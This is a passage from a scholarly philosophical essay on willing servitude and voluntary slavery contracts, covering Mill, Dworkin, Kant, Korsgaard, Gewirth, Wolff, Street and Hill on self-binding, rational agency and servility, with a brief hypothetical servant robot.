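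Frederick describes a servant with the same problem. The "weak-willed slave" would find fulfilment in service but knows that he would quit when it became hard, so he wants a master who can hold him to it. Frederick compares him to a patient who enters a detoxification programme knowing that the staff will ignore his requests for drugs. Suppose he runs no risk of lasting discontent, but after two years a passing gloom would lead him to leave for good. If he can leave, he gets two contented years and eighteen independent ones, worth 128 in total. If he can't, he gets 200, so the right to leave would make him 72 worse off.

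Self-binding can therefore be rational, but the Ulysses analogy does not support binding oneself for life. Ulysses needs the ropes only until the ship has passed the Sirens, he knows what danger he is guarding against, and his crew are taking him home, as he wants. An irrevocable bond holds the servant whatever his reason for changing his mind, even if he finds out after ten years that his master is a bully. A notice period or a fixed term would be enough to keep him from quitting over a bad week.

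Frederick also settles on fixed terms. He thinks everyone has to find out by trial and error which kind of life suits them, and that even someone who has enjoyed years of service may later find it unbearable. He therefore rejects contracts for life but would have courts enforce renewable terms of up to, say, five years. The owner could not kill the slave, and before signing, the candidate might have to defend her plan to someone trained to challenge it. For the signer in the example, five years would be slightly too long. A five-year term is worth about 29 to her, compared with 30 for five years of independence, while a four-year term is worth about 26, compared with 24 for four years of independence. The exact figures don't matter much, but they show how quickly a risk of discontent outweighs the benefit of a longer commitment.

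Frederick argues that letting the servant leave whenever she likes would, for some people, spoil the relationship by turning it into play-acting. Someone who dreads decisions would still have to keep deciding whether to stay. He may be right about such people, but the signer in the example has more to fear from being trapped. Even if knowing that she could leave made a contented year of service no better for her than an independent one, she would get 120 with the right to leave, compared with −34 under the irrevocable bond.

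### Mill on the freedom not to be free

Although John Stuart Mill opposes interfering with people for their own good, he reaches a firmer conclusion in *On Liberty* (1859), that the law is right to treat a contract of self-enslavement as void. He argues that we leave people alone in their own affairs out of concern for their liberty, and because someone's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty. His staying is then no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave. Mill concludes that the sale defeats the purpose of letting him decide what to do with himself, and that the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free".

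The point about evidence is a good one, because if the signer may leave, each year she stays gives us some reason to think she is content, and an enforceable bond takes that reason away. Dworkin quotes a related passage from *Principles of Political Economy*, in which Mill says we should trust people's judgement of their own interests less when they decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future, which is almost exactly what the signer does.

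But Dworkin thinks part of the argument in *On Liberty* is mistaken. The fact that a slave later stays may not be evidence that slavery is good for him, but the law has to judge the choice he makes when he agrees to the contract. He makes that choice freely, and he may be correct that the contract serves his interests best. Dworkin also accuses Mill of fudging the meaning of "freedom" in the last step, because a person can freely choose to become unfree, just as a sober person can decide to get drunk.

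In Dworkin's own version, the main reason not to allow the contract is to preserve the signer's liberty to make future choices. From this he derives the narrow principle that we may restrict someone for her own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for her. He argues that fully rational people, knowing they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or foolish, would agree in advance to some protection, as a kind of insurance, against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Selling oneself for life has all three features. Learning chess, in Dworkin's example, may also be hard to undo, because a good player finds it difficult to give up, but it doesn't put a whole way of life at risk.

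The insurance argument applies better to the signer than to the designed servant. She might well pay a premium to avoid a 5% yearly risk of a miserable life, but a servant that could never become discontented has nothing to insure against.

### Marriage, enlistment and vows

If we may void a contract because it closes off future choices, we could question many respectable commitments, including marriage, which Mill discusses. He reports the view of Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and statesman, that contracts for personal service should bind only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to. Mill finds this too simple, because a spouse who has encouraged the other to build a life on the marriage has moral obligations that such a declaration doesn't end. But he thinks these obligations should make little difference to either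 spouse's *legal* freedom to leave. He doubts that any contract, except those about money, should leave people with no liberty at all to withdraw.

Marriage therefore passes Mill's test only if there is a right to divorce. A nun's vow of lifelong obedience also passes, at least in a modern state, where no court would force her back to the convent. She may promise to submit as completely as any slave, and Mill has no objection to her living that way. The willing servant could likewise vow to serve and keep that vow all her life. Mill's argument is against legal force, which she would face only if she tried to leave.

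Enlistment is a much harder case for Mill. A recruit who signs on for four years can't simply resign, and the army may punish him if he deserts. It may also order him somewhere he is likely to die, which would end his future choices. Mill could say that the law enforces the contract for the sake of others, because the country needs defending. This works in wartime, but it is a weaker explanation of why a peacetime army may hold a bandsman to his term. If Mill replies that four years isn't very long, Frederick can say the same about the fixed-term slave in his example, who is unfree for about as long. The soldier still gives up less, because he keeps legal rights against his officers, while the slave has only the protection of the criminal law against her owner.

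Mill's and Dworkin's arguments therefore have limited force against willing servitude in general. They make a good case against irrevocable bonds, a doubtful one against long fixed terms, and hardly any against service that the servant may end.

### Maximising freedom or respecting it

Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, reports that critics have also called Mill inconsistent because he wanted the state to stay neutral about how people should live, yet condemned ways of life that lack autonomy, such as that of a servile wife. The ban on selling oneself into slavery invites a similar charge. It seems to treat freedom as a quantity, removing one free choice today to preserve more of them later. On that reasoning, the state might stop a gifted violinist from practising ten hours a day, since a law degree would leave her with more options. But respecting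 her freedom surely means letting her make choices that narrow her later options.

Dworkin has a partial defence. His principle makes preserving a wider range of freedom necessary, but not sufficient, to justify a restriction. He also puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to use the least restrictive means. This protects the violinist but doesn't explain why the signer's present choice should count for less than her later ones, and Dworkin himself says that being able to choose is a good regardless of how wisely one chooses.

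In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the results. A restriction may increase someone's future freedom, but it reduces her autonomy because somebody else has taken over her decision. A court that voids a slavery contract may therefore leave the signer with more options but less authority over her own life. Arneson sides with Mill's general ban on paternalism and is wary of justifying interference by setting a very strict standard for voluntary choice.

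Mill's defenders can answer that refusing to enforce a contract is an unusually mild kind of interference. The signer may serve today and quit tomorrow, so the law respects her choice on both days. She loses only the legal power to bind herself. That is still a loss, both for the weak-willed servant and for the parent with a sick child, who can't raise the money this way because a master is unlikely to pay much for a promise that no court will enforce.

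Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery*, thinks both Mill and Dworkin picked the wrong value. He argues that freedom matters only as a means to autonomy, which can be shallow or deep. Someone has shallow autonomy when she acts on a desire she wants to have, as when she drinks coffee and is happy to be a person who wants coffee. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which involves thinking about whether one's desires and values are worth having and shaping a life accordingly. Giving up particular choices can serve self-rule. For example, a patient may leave treatment decisions to her doctor so that she can get on with the life she has planned.

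Sneddon nevertheless regards self-sale as unjust, even though the signer does it to herself. The right to self-rule belongs to anyone who has the capacity for this kind of reflection, and in humans that capacity depends on physical structures, chiefly in the brain. Signing a contract doesn't change those structures. Since a person's moral status can't change unless something it depends on changes, the signer keeps the same right to direct her life as her owner has, and a state that treats her otherwise is treating equals unequally. Sneddon also uses this argument to answer the bioethicist Richard Doerflinger, who argued that if we ban self-sale to protect freedom, we should also oppose assisted suicide, because death ends freedom completely. Sneddon replies that suicide doesn't involve the same mistake, because it destroys the capacity on which the right depends, and that a considered decision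 to die can be an exercise of self-rule.

Sneddon's argument avoids the charge of maximising freedom, but it seems to rule out ordinary promises too. If I promise you my car, my brain is the same afterwards, yet I owe you something new because I made the promise. Similarly, the signer might keep her full moral status and all her capacities while waiving a right that people with that status normally hold. To reject this possibility, Sneddon would have to show that nobody can waive the right to self-rule, but the patient who hands over decisions about her treatment has waived at least a little of it.

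Another way to avoid the charge is to appeal to the effects on other people instead of the signer's good. Frederick cites the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who considers these effects in *Harm to Self* (1986). The public would have to pay to monitor and enforce slavery contracts, and people who knew that there were slaves among them might be distressed or grow used to suffering. Frederick replies that the parties can pay for the monitoring and enforcement themselves. He adds that we don't forbid affection between people of different races because it upsets some onlookers, or nationalist ideas because they make some people callous.

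The reply about money is fair, but enforcement involves more than money. A court would only have to enforce the contract against a servant who wanted to leave, so its officers would regularly be returning frightened people to their owners. That seems much more likely to harden people than the sight of a contented butler. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* quotes a related point from Rothbard, that a labourer who submits willingly is not yet a slave, and that once the master has to use violence the slavery is no longer voluntary. Rothbard was relying on a definition of slavery as forced, but force is needed only against an unwilling servant whichever definition we use. If the courts refused to enforce the bond of a servant designed never to want to leave, neither the servant nor its master would lose anything.

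## Whether reason requires an agent to will its own freedom

If reason only helps people get what they already want, a contented servant who places no value on freedom has no reason to want it. Some philosophers think she is committed to her freedom anyway because she is an agent, someone who acts for reasons, and they argue that nobody can act for reasons without taking a certain view of her own freedom. If willing servitude contradicts that view, a fully rational agent can't will it, however much she would enjoy it. This would be a powerful objection because it would apply to the signer, the deferential wife and the laundry robot, as long as each of them acts for reasons.

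Kant and three American philosophers, Christine Korsgaard, Alan Gewirth and Robert Paul Wolff, each argue from something that acting involves to a claim about freedom. They don't all mean the same thing by freedom, and none of their conclusions mentions servitude, so a critic of servitude has to add a step to each argument.

### Kant on acting under the idea of freedom

At 4:448 of the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that a rational being can't act at all without thinking of itself as free:

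1. A rational being acts on its own judgement of what to do.
2. It can't knowingly let something outside its reason settle how it judges, because it would then credit the judgement to that outside influence and not to its reason.
3. So it has to regard its reason as the author of the principles it acts on.
4. To regard one's reason this way is to regard one's will as free, so a rational being can act only under the idea of its own freedom.
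5. *Added to reach servitude:* someone who wills to live under another's direction wills that the other person's reason should settle how she judges.

An example makes the second step easier to accept. Suppose I am sure that a rope bridge will hold me, and then learn that a hypnotist planted this confidence in me. I can no longer treat it as my judgement about the bridge, so I have to look at the ropes again and make up my own mind.

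Kant relies only on the idea of freedom and doesn't claim to have proved that anyone is free. He explains in a footnote that the idea is enough for his purposes, because the laws that would hold for a truly free being also hold for one that can't act without thinking itself free. He then worries that he has argued in a circle, from freedom to the moral law and back, and he tries to escape by saying that we belong both to the world of the senses and to an "intelligible" world behind it. That solution is doubtful, but the argument about servitude needs only his claim that an agent has to think of itself as free when it acts.

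The added step is false of most servants. Suppose the signer's owner tells her to paint the fence green. She may think the choice of colour is his, or that she likes to please him, and conclude that she should paint it green. She reasons from the fact of his order, much as a pilot reasons from air traffic control's instructions, and she still uses her own reason to decide to obey. She can also decide, just as freely, to make obedience her general policy.

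Kant's argument does rule out a servant thinking of herself, while she paints for her owner, as a tool that makes no decisions. But like Ellerman's hired criminal, she can serve without transferring her decisions to someone else.

The argument also concerns only what an agent must think *while* she acts. Someone who takes a sleeping pill thinks of herself as free when she swallows it, even though she wants to stop acting for eight hours. So Kant's claim at 4:448 doesn't show that an agent must want to remain an agent, let alone that she must want to be independent of other people.

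### The Stoic slave

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who lived in the first and second centuries and had been a slave, thought that a slave's will could be perfectly free. In the *Discourses* he imagines telling a tyrant that the tyrant may chain his leg, but that not even Zeus can overpower his will. He held that a slave is free if he wants only what depends on his own choices, and that a consul who lives in fear of losing the emperor's favour is a slave.

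Epictetus also describes a slave who longs for his freedom and eventually gets it. The man then has to flatter people for his dinners, falls miserably in love, and begins to miss the master who fed him, clothed him and nursed him when he was ill. Epictetus thinks the man was unfree all along, because before and after his release he made his happiness depend on things that other people control. He isn't recommending that the man go back to his master.

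This is a serious difficulty for anyone who argues from the nature of agency that servitude is wrong. If the freedom that every agent must claim is the Stoic kind, no master can take it and no one can give it away by contract, so agreeing to serve doesn't conflict with it. If it is external freedom, independence of another person's choice, then people can evidently act and reason without it, as enslaved people have always done. Acting therefore can't commit us to believing that we have external freedom. At most it might commit us to *wanting* it, or to claiming it from others, and that needs a separate argument. Korsgaard bases hers on the value of our capacity to choose, and Gewirth bases his on what we need in order to use that capacity.

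### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard begins with a difference between people and other animals. An animal that wants something simply goes after it, she thinks, whereas a human being can notice the desire, step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. Her argument can be put as follows:

1. A reflective agent can't act on a desire unless she treats it as a reason.
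2. To tell which desires are reasons, she needs what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion.
3. She could give up most of these identities, but she can't give up needing some identity or other, because that need comes from being a reflective human being.
4. If she takes any of her identities to give her reasons, she must also think it matters that the human being who needs them can live by them.
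5. So if she has any reason to act, she must value her own humanity.
6. *Added to reach servitude:* someone who values her humanity can't consistently put its exercise under another person's direction.

Korsgaard calls this a new model of an argument she finds in Kant. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes her earlier version, which starts with the things we choose and asks what makes them good. A train ticket is good because I want to visit my sister, and the visit is good because I have chosen it as an end. If we keep asking, Korsgaard argues, we reach the power of rational choice, which must be good unconditionally.

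The earlier version has an obvious gap, because our choices might make things good without our power to choose being good. A tennis umpire's call, similarly, can settle that a ball is out without the umpire being out. The newer version is less exposed to this objection because it concerns what a person can go on endorsing once she understands where her reasons come from. If I learn that I care about my work only because I need something to care about, and I also think it doesn't matter at all whether my needs are met, it is hard to see how I could keep taking my work seriously.

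A willing servant can accept all of this. "Servant" may be her practical identity, and Korsgaard allows for many such identities, including that of an egoist and even that of someone who thinks of herself as a slave to her passions. Korsgaard also doesn't say that valuing one's humanity excludes a life of service. She aims to show where obligations come from and leaves their content largely open.

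One of Korsgaard's examples does raise a difficulty for some willing servants. She describes someone who argues that people need ties to a particular community. He is appealing to what human beings need, not speaking as a member of his own village or church, and he assumes that it matters whether they get it. Similarly, a servant who says that she would be lost without a master is giving her own need as part of her reason for serving, so she can't coherently add that her master's wishes are the only thing in the world that matters. Many devoted servants would never make that further claim, and the difficulty doesn't apply to them.

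### Limiting a capacity that one values

Korsgaard's conclusion bears on servitude only if valuing a capacity rules out limiting its use, which it generally doesn't. A singer who values her voice may rest it for months. A monk may take a vow of silence without thinking speech is worthless, and he might say he gives it up because it is worth so much. Destroying a capacity is harder to reconcile with valuing it. If the singer let someone damage her throat to win a bet, we would doubt that she had ever valued her voice.

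Servitude falls between these cases. The signer still uses her capacity to set ends all day, when she decides how to get a stain out or which room to clean first, but she has handed over the choice of the larger ends that these small ones serve. She gives up more than the singer does, but her capacity is intact, and she could direct it to other ends tomorrow if nobody stopped her.

Permanence causes more trouble for the signer. On Korsgaard's account, a desire, including the desire to serve, gives her a reason only if she endorses it on reflection. If she no longer endorses serving after ten years, her owner's orders give her no reason to obey, unless her old promise does. Korsgaard does allow that when people marry, become friends or form a state, their united will may have authority over what each of them does. An owner might claim to have formed such a will with his servant, but if he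 decides everything and she only agrees, the will is his alone.

On Korsgaard's view, the signer has some reason not to will a bond that is supposed to hold whatever she later thinks, but little reason not to serve for as long as she endorses it. Even the reason against the bond may not be decisive, because Korsgaard denies that the obligations of our shared humanity always override those of our more particular identities. A servant's loyalty to one household, for example, might sometimes take priority.

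### Gewirth on the rights an agent must claim

Epictetus could think what he liked in chains, but he couldn't go for a walk. Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is about the conditions people need for getting things done, so it comes closer to external freedom than Kant's or Korsgaard's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out from the point of view of someone who is acting for a purpose:

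1. I think my purpose is worth achieving, and I need freedom and well-being to achieve this or almost any other purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
2. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I have to accept that every other agent has it too.
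6. *Added to reach servitude:* an agent who must claim a right to freedom can't consistently waive it.

Gewirth defines freedom as control over one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food, and also includes protection from theft and broken promises, and things that widen what a person can do, such as education and self-esteem. The argument applies even to agents with bad purposes, such as a burglar, because he thinks his burglary is worth doing. Gewirth claims that an agent who denies having rights to freedom and well-being contradicts herself. He does not try to deduce those rights from the bare fact that people act.

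The move from the third step to the fourth looks too quick. A boxer has to stay on his feet to win, and he very much wants to, but he doesn't think he has a right to. Gewirth could answer that the boxer has accepted the rules for a purpose of his own, and that nobody can accept the loss of freedom and well-being in general, because every purpose depends on them. This shows why an agent must mind losing them. It is less clear whether minding that much amounts to claiming a right to them, since I may badly need your help without believing that you owe it to me.

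Even if the argument works, Gewirth himself does not take it to rule out voluntary servitude. *Reason and Morality* allows that a person may give herself into slavery or some similar dependency if her choice is unforced, she knows what she is doing, and she is calm. Under those conditions, other people may not stop her, just as they may not force a blood transfusion on an adult whose religion forbids it.

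An agent can consistently claim a right to freedom and agree to be directed by someone else. In claiming the right, she denies that others may interfere with her against her will, and she uses that right when she invites someone to direct her. Similarly, if I claim a right to my bicycle, I am saying that you may not take it without my consent, and I don't contradict that claim by lending it to you.

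Nevertheless, the waiver has limits. Beyleveld and Pattinson, who build on Gewirth's work, hold that these rights are inalienable, but they also accept the will conception, which treats a right as a kind of control over what others owe the right-holder. The two claims are consistent if we distinguish waiving a right from losing it for good. A patient who agrees to an uncomfortable examination waives her right not to be touched, and she can end the waiver by telling the doctor to stop. If she could no longer do that, she would have lost the right.

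That distinction gives us a Gewirthian argument against a permanent bond, although it goes further than Gewirth does. The signer goes on acting after she signs. If she wants to leave next year, she will have a purpose and need freedom to pursue it. She will then have to claim a right to that freedom on the same ground as before, that she is an agent, and her signature can't have removed that ground. So she can rationally let her owner direct her today, but she can't rationally think that she has signed away her claim to stop him.

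An opponent will object that this would let people out of every promise they came to regret. The best answer is that most promises leave us in control of most of what we do. If I promise to deliver a parcel on Friday, I can still decide how to spend the rest of the week, and Gewirth's right covers the general conditions of acting, not every option. The lifelong gardener is a harder case, because forty hours a week until death is a great deal to promise, and Gewirth's argument gives no exact point at which a promise becomes too much.

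The signer still needs control over her own actions after she signs, because a servant has work to do. One therefore can't object that she needs her freedom only until she has signed, though that may be a fair description of suicide, which Gewirth doesn't regard as a moral wrong. However, her master wants her to have that much control. On Gewirth's view, the laundry robot therefore has a right to freedom if it is an agent at all, but it may never want to do anything that its duties prevent.

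### Wolff's duty to judge for oneself

A servant who keeps her rights and may leave at any time can still do whatever she is told without thinking about it. Wolff's argument is about her. Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, maintains that individual autonomy and the authority of the state exclude each other, and he builds this on an account of what responsible people owe to their own judgement:

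1. People can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, so they are responsible for what they do.
2. Anyone with these abilities ought to *take* responsibility, which means trying to find out what she ought to do.
3. A person who takes responsibility makes the final decision herself. She may do what someone else tells her, but not *because* he has told her.
4. So each of us has a continuing duty to be autonomous as far as we can.
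5. *Added to reach servitude:* a servant does what her master says because he says it, so she neglects this duty.

Wolff thinks Rousseau was right that nobody can become a slave by choice, if this means that even slaves remain responsible for their acts. But he thinks Rousseau was wrong if he meant that people can't put themselves into a condition of "servitude and mindless obedience". According to Wolff, they can and often do. A person can forfeit autonomy but not responsibility, so a servant who obeys a wicked order without thinking is to blame both for the act and for not having thought.

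Wolff's argument shows at most that a person who forfeits her judgement does something she ought not to do, not that willing servitude is impossible or self-contradictory. Wolff also allows exceptions, accepting that it can be reasonable to follow my doctor's orders although I then give up my independence of judgement about my health. He wonders whether it is ever reasonable to keep that independence in a world that depends so heavily on experts. He also says that citizens ought to learn enough science to follow debates about nuclear policy. If the duty is that demanding, most voters neglect it, just as the servant does.

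Following someone's orders need not mean forfeiting one's judgement, either. Wolff imagines himself on a sinking ship where the captain is giving orders about the lifeboats. He may do what the captain says because confusion would be dangerous, and he would do the same for a passenger whose orders everyone was following. Wolff doesn't count this as obedience, since he doesn't accept that the captain has authority over him. Similarly, a servant who wants her master to be comfortable can treat his instructions as information, because he knows better than she does what makes him comfortable. Baugh's *Strange anarchy*, a study of Wolff's anarchism, likewise argues that some forms of authority are compatible with individual autonomy.

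A servant fails Wolff's test if she has stopped asking whether what she does is right. She has reason to ask even in Bales's case, where the work never requires anything immoral, because she can know this only if she or someone else has checked. Long and happy experience of a decent master gives her good reason to check less often, but it would be rash to stop altogether, because people change and the master may take on a dishonest business partner.

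### Why be an agent at all?

Korsgaard's argument is what philosophers call constitutivist, because it tries to derive what we ought to do from what makes us agents. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to all such arguments. He compares being an agent to playing chess. A chess player has to move her bishop diagonally, but this rule gives her no reason to do so unless she has a reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch argues, even if agents must have a particular aim, we can still ask why we should be agents. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks that aim and doesn't mind lacking it.

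A willing servant could borrow this reply and say that if a true agent has to will her own freedom, then she must be something slightly different from an agent, but she still does her work.

Korsgaard answers that we have no such alternative. A human being has to act, and to act for reasons, and she would have no reason to do anything if she refused to value herself under any description. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, supports this answer with two differences between agency and chess. First, whatever else we do on purpose, including playing chess and giving it up, we do as agents. Second, we can stand outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but when we ask whether to go on being agents, we are already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent who argues with us is therefore already exercising the agency it claims not to care about,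 and so is the servant as soon as she starts to defend herself.

The concessions in Ferrero's reply matter more for servitude than the reply itself. He accepts that a person can deliberately leave agency, by falling asleep or by suicide. She must meet the standards of agency until she has carried out her plan, but the plan can be perfectly rational. In a note he adds that someone might find it attractive to become a creature that is no longer an agent of the full kind. If an agent may sometimes have good reason to stop being one, then the inescapability of agency can't by itself show that she may not place her agency at someone else's service. Ferrero also defends only this inescapability and leaves open whether any substantive rule follows from it.

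Other replies to Enoch don't rely on inescapability. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. A father, for example, has reasons to look after his child even if he had no good reason to become a father. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

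The willing servant gains little from Enoch's objection in any case. She plans her day, weighs one task against another and explains why she likes her life, so she is an agent, and any rule that applies to all agents applies to her. She would do better to deny that all agents must will their own freedom.

### Street and the coherent servant

The American philosopher Sharon Street provides that defence. She agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on an agent's own point of view, but disagrees about how much every such point of view must contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes Kantian constructivism as basing moral truths on considerations about practical reason and its relation to agency. Street's version, Humean constructivism, holds that what a person has reason to do depends on the values she happens to start with, and that human beings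 have similar reasons only because they happen to have similar values and circumstances.

Street's best-known example is a perfectly coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun and whose other values fit with this one. Street accepts that he would have conclusive reason to torture. The willing servant could be just as coherent, though much nicer. She values service most, her other values support it, and freedom is not among them. If Street is right, the servant has made no mistake, and more reflection would not lead her to want independence.

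A Kantian can reply that even Street's agents have to want the means to their ends. Caligula and the servant must both care about being able to do what they have decided to do. But this establishes only Gewirth's first step, that freedom is valuable as a means, and a servant may need very little of it.

Street seems to have the stronger position on external freedom, because it is hard to say what her coherent servant has overlooked. Korsgaard's position is stronger on self-worth. A servant might treat her wish to serve as an excellent reason to do so, while also believing that it makes no difference whether her wishes come true. These attitudes seem to conflict, whatever else she values. A follower of Street could correctly reply that people live with such tensions all the time, but a *fully* rational agent is not supposed to.

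### What a rational agent can still will

If we grant each philosopher's conclusion, and add only what follows from it, the four arguments limit a fully rational agent in different ways.

| Argument | What the agent cannot rationally will or think | What she can still will |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | That she acts and someone else does all her judging | To obey another person, even for life, because she judges that she should |
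| Korsgaard | That she has reasons to serve although her own humanity has no value | To devote herself to another's ends for as long as she endorses doing so |
| Gewirth | That others may take away her freedom without her consent | To let someone direct her, with a claim to stop them later |
| Wolff | To obey without judging for herself, unless she has a good reason to defer | To follow orders she has judged to be acceptable, and to rely on experts |

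Wolff's entry differs in kind from the others because he thinks people can will mindless obedience but usually ought not to. In Gewirth's row, the claim to stop later depends on treating the rights he defends as inalienable.

The signer may therefore rationally decide to serve for life and keep to that decision. But if Korsgaard or Gewirth is right, she can't rationally will that her owner keep his authority over her after she stops agreeing to it. The laundry robot may rationally go on washing clothes forever, provided it would refuse an order to kill the cat. The deferential wife may rationally go on choosing the clothes her husband likes, as long as she doesn't do it because she thinks she counts for less than he does.

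## Servility as a wrong to oneself

Someone who thinks she counts for less than other people is mistaken about herself. Kant thinks she is also morally at fault, even if she harms nobody else, because he believes we each have a duty to ourselves not to be servile. Such a duty would help critics of willing servitude, who need a wrong that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. But they have to show that willing servants are servile and that it makes sense to owe a duty to oneself.

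### Kant on cringing and grovelling

In his discussion of servility in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:434–437), Kant argues that a man's dignity entitles him to regard himself as the equal of every other member of his species. He can demand their respect, and he must not forfeit it. He should therefore pursue his ends without cringing as though he were begging for a favour.

Kant adds that people should not become another man's vassal or let others trample on their rights with impunity. They should not take on debts they can't secure, accept favours they could do without, or flatter anyone. He thinks it unworthy to whimper, even in pain, and contrary to human dignity to kneel, even before heavenly things. He also mocks the Germans for marking every difference in rank with a special title or word for "you". He concludes that whoever makes himself a worm can't complain when people tread on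 him.

Some of the advice on Kant's list is odd, since a man who cries out when he breaks his leg hasn't lowered himself before anyone. The advice about rights and favours is better, but it still concerns outward behaviour, whereas Kant's reason for it concerns self-esteem. A reckless borrower may think himself anyone's equal, so the items on the list are at best signs of servility.

Kant condemns servility but still expects humility. True humility, he says at 6:435–436, comes from honestly comparing oneself with the moral law, which everyone falls short of. He sees no duty to rank oneself below other people, and he condemns belittling oneself to win someone's favour as false humility. A humble person can therefore admit that she has behaved terribly without thinking, as a servile person would, that her failings put her neighbour above her and give him the right to order her about.

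A willing servant might follow nearly all of Kant's advice by being thrifty, owing nobody money and never flattering her master. *Do not become the servants of men* defends a broader duty from Kant's lectures of the mid-1780s, the duty not to let other people use us. This duty seems to apply to her directly, but it also applies to every shopkeeper unless "use" means using someone *merely* as a means.

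### Hill's three servile people

Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, tries to identify what is wrong with servility without relying on Kant's list. He suspects that servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. But he sees why people doubt this, because if the servile sacrifice only their own interests, it is unclear what right anyone else has to complain.

Hill describes three people. The first, the Uncle Tom, is a black man who steps aside for white people, says nothing when less qualified white men take his job, and is grateful for whatever the white authorities allow him. He believes that black people are owed less, and isn't just pretending to in order to stay safe. The second, the Self-Deprecator, knows he has done badly by his own standards and everyone else's. He infers that he has no claim to decent treatment, even from strangers who have nothing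 to do with his failures.

The third is the Deferential Wife, whom Hill describes in a passage quoted in Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives*. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below her husband's. She moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She loves him, but Hill says her conduct isn't simply an expression of love. Her deference also isn't a trade in which he defers to her in other matters.

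The Uncle Tom is wrong about which rights he has. The Self-Deprecator thinks people have to earn basic rights, as they earn praise or promotion. The wife's mistake is harder to identify, because she can reply that nobody is violating her rights when she is glad to serve. Hill answers that she doesn't understand what she is supposedly giving up. If she thinks that serving is a woman's place, she hasn't waived her claim to an equal say, because she doesn't believe she has one.

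A person can also understand her rights but care too little about them. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, describes his earlier view as covering both being unaware of one's equal status and valuing it less than one should. Suppose a clerk knows that his manager has no right to mock his accent in front of customers, but he laughs along because the manager lets him leave early on Fridays. He understands his equal status but trades it for a small benefit.

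### From respect for morality to self-respect

Hill argues that servility is objectionable because it shows a lack of respect for morality itself. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has certain basic moral rights, equal to everyone else's.
2. Everyone ought to respect morality, including this system of rights.
3. Someone who fully respects a system of rights wants to know her own place in it, affirms that place, and doesn't lightly put up with violations of it.
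4. A servile person either doesn't understand her place or doesn't care enough about it.
5. So she doesn't fully respect morality, and she ought not to be servile.

The third step is the controversial one. A footballer might never foul anyone but think it is all right for others to foul him. He respects the other players, but he acts as though the rules had an exception for him, so there is something odd about his respect for the rules. He might be a forgiving man, but Hill can allow for that, because forgiving someone involves thinking that they did wrong.

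It is less clear that an honest mistake shows disrespect. The Uncle Tom may believe that he is owed less only because everyone he has ever met has told him so. Hill's argument works better against the clerk, who knows his standing and doesn't care, than against someone whom his oppressors have deceived. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two arguments for absolving such people of responsibility, Susan Wolf's that circumstances can determine a person's reasons and acts, and Sarah Buss's that circumstances can excuse them. That seems severe on someone who has had no real chance to learn that she is an equal, though we can say that her attitude is bad without blaming her for it.

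Hill thinks people can waive many rights. The wife may let her husband choose where they live, as long as she knows she doesn't have to. But Hill suggests, in a Kantian spirit, that there is at least one right that consent can't remove, the right to a minimum of respect from other people. They must acknowledge, in what they say and do, that she is their moral equal. If she agrees to humiliations that deny this, she acts as though she could waive this right.

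Hill does little to prove that consent has this limit, but there is an argument for it. A husband who defends himself by pointing out that his wife agreed is relying on her authority to decide what he may do. He can't use that authority to show that she has none. She can still agree to a lot, including rude jokes between friends and playing somebody's footstool on stage, since neither has to imply that she is anyone's inferior.

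### Knowing one's rights and still deferring

The doctoral dissertation *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife* introduces a friend of the wife, the anti-feminist. She too is committed to deferring to her husband in every area of their life together, but she has made this choice autonomously. If she also knows that she is his equal and values that fact, she isn't servile on Hill's account, however similar the two marriages look from outside.

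A deferential wife can value her equal standing even if she never invokes it. If we measure how much people value their rights by how often they insist on them, everyone who habitually defers will count as servile, and Hill's distinction between conduct and attitude disappears. Her reaction when someone takes her deference for granted is more revealing. Suppose her husband says, "Of course you'll cook on Sunday, what else are you for?" She may be happy to cook and still object to his reason, whereas a servile wife would see nothing wrong with it.

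Marilyn Friedman, in *Moral Integrity and the Deferential Wife* (1985), treats the wife's deference as a problem for her moral integrity. If she adopts her husband's values without examining them, she has no moral judgement of her own, and if he cheats his tenants, she will help him do it. A woman could know all her rights and still defer in this way, so Hill's test would miss the problem. But the main victims here are the tenants. The integrity objection also barely applies to a wife whose husband is thoroughly decent.

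Baron (1985) considers critical deference in *Servility, critical deference and the deferential wife*. A wife might examine each of her husband's wishes, find nothing wrong with it, and then put it ahead of her own. Her integrity seems intact, but she may still be servile if she defers each time because she believes that his wishes are more important for being his. Hill can explain what has gone wrong in that marriage, which an appeal to integrity alone can't do.

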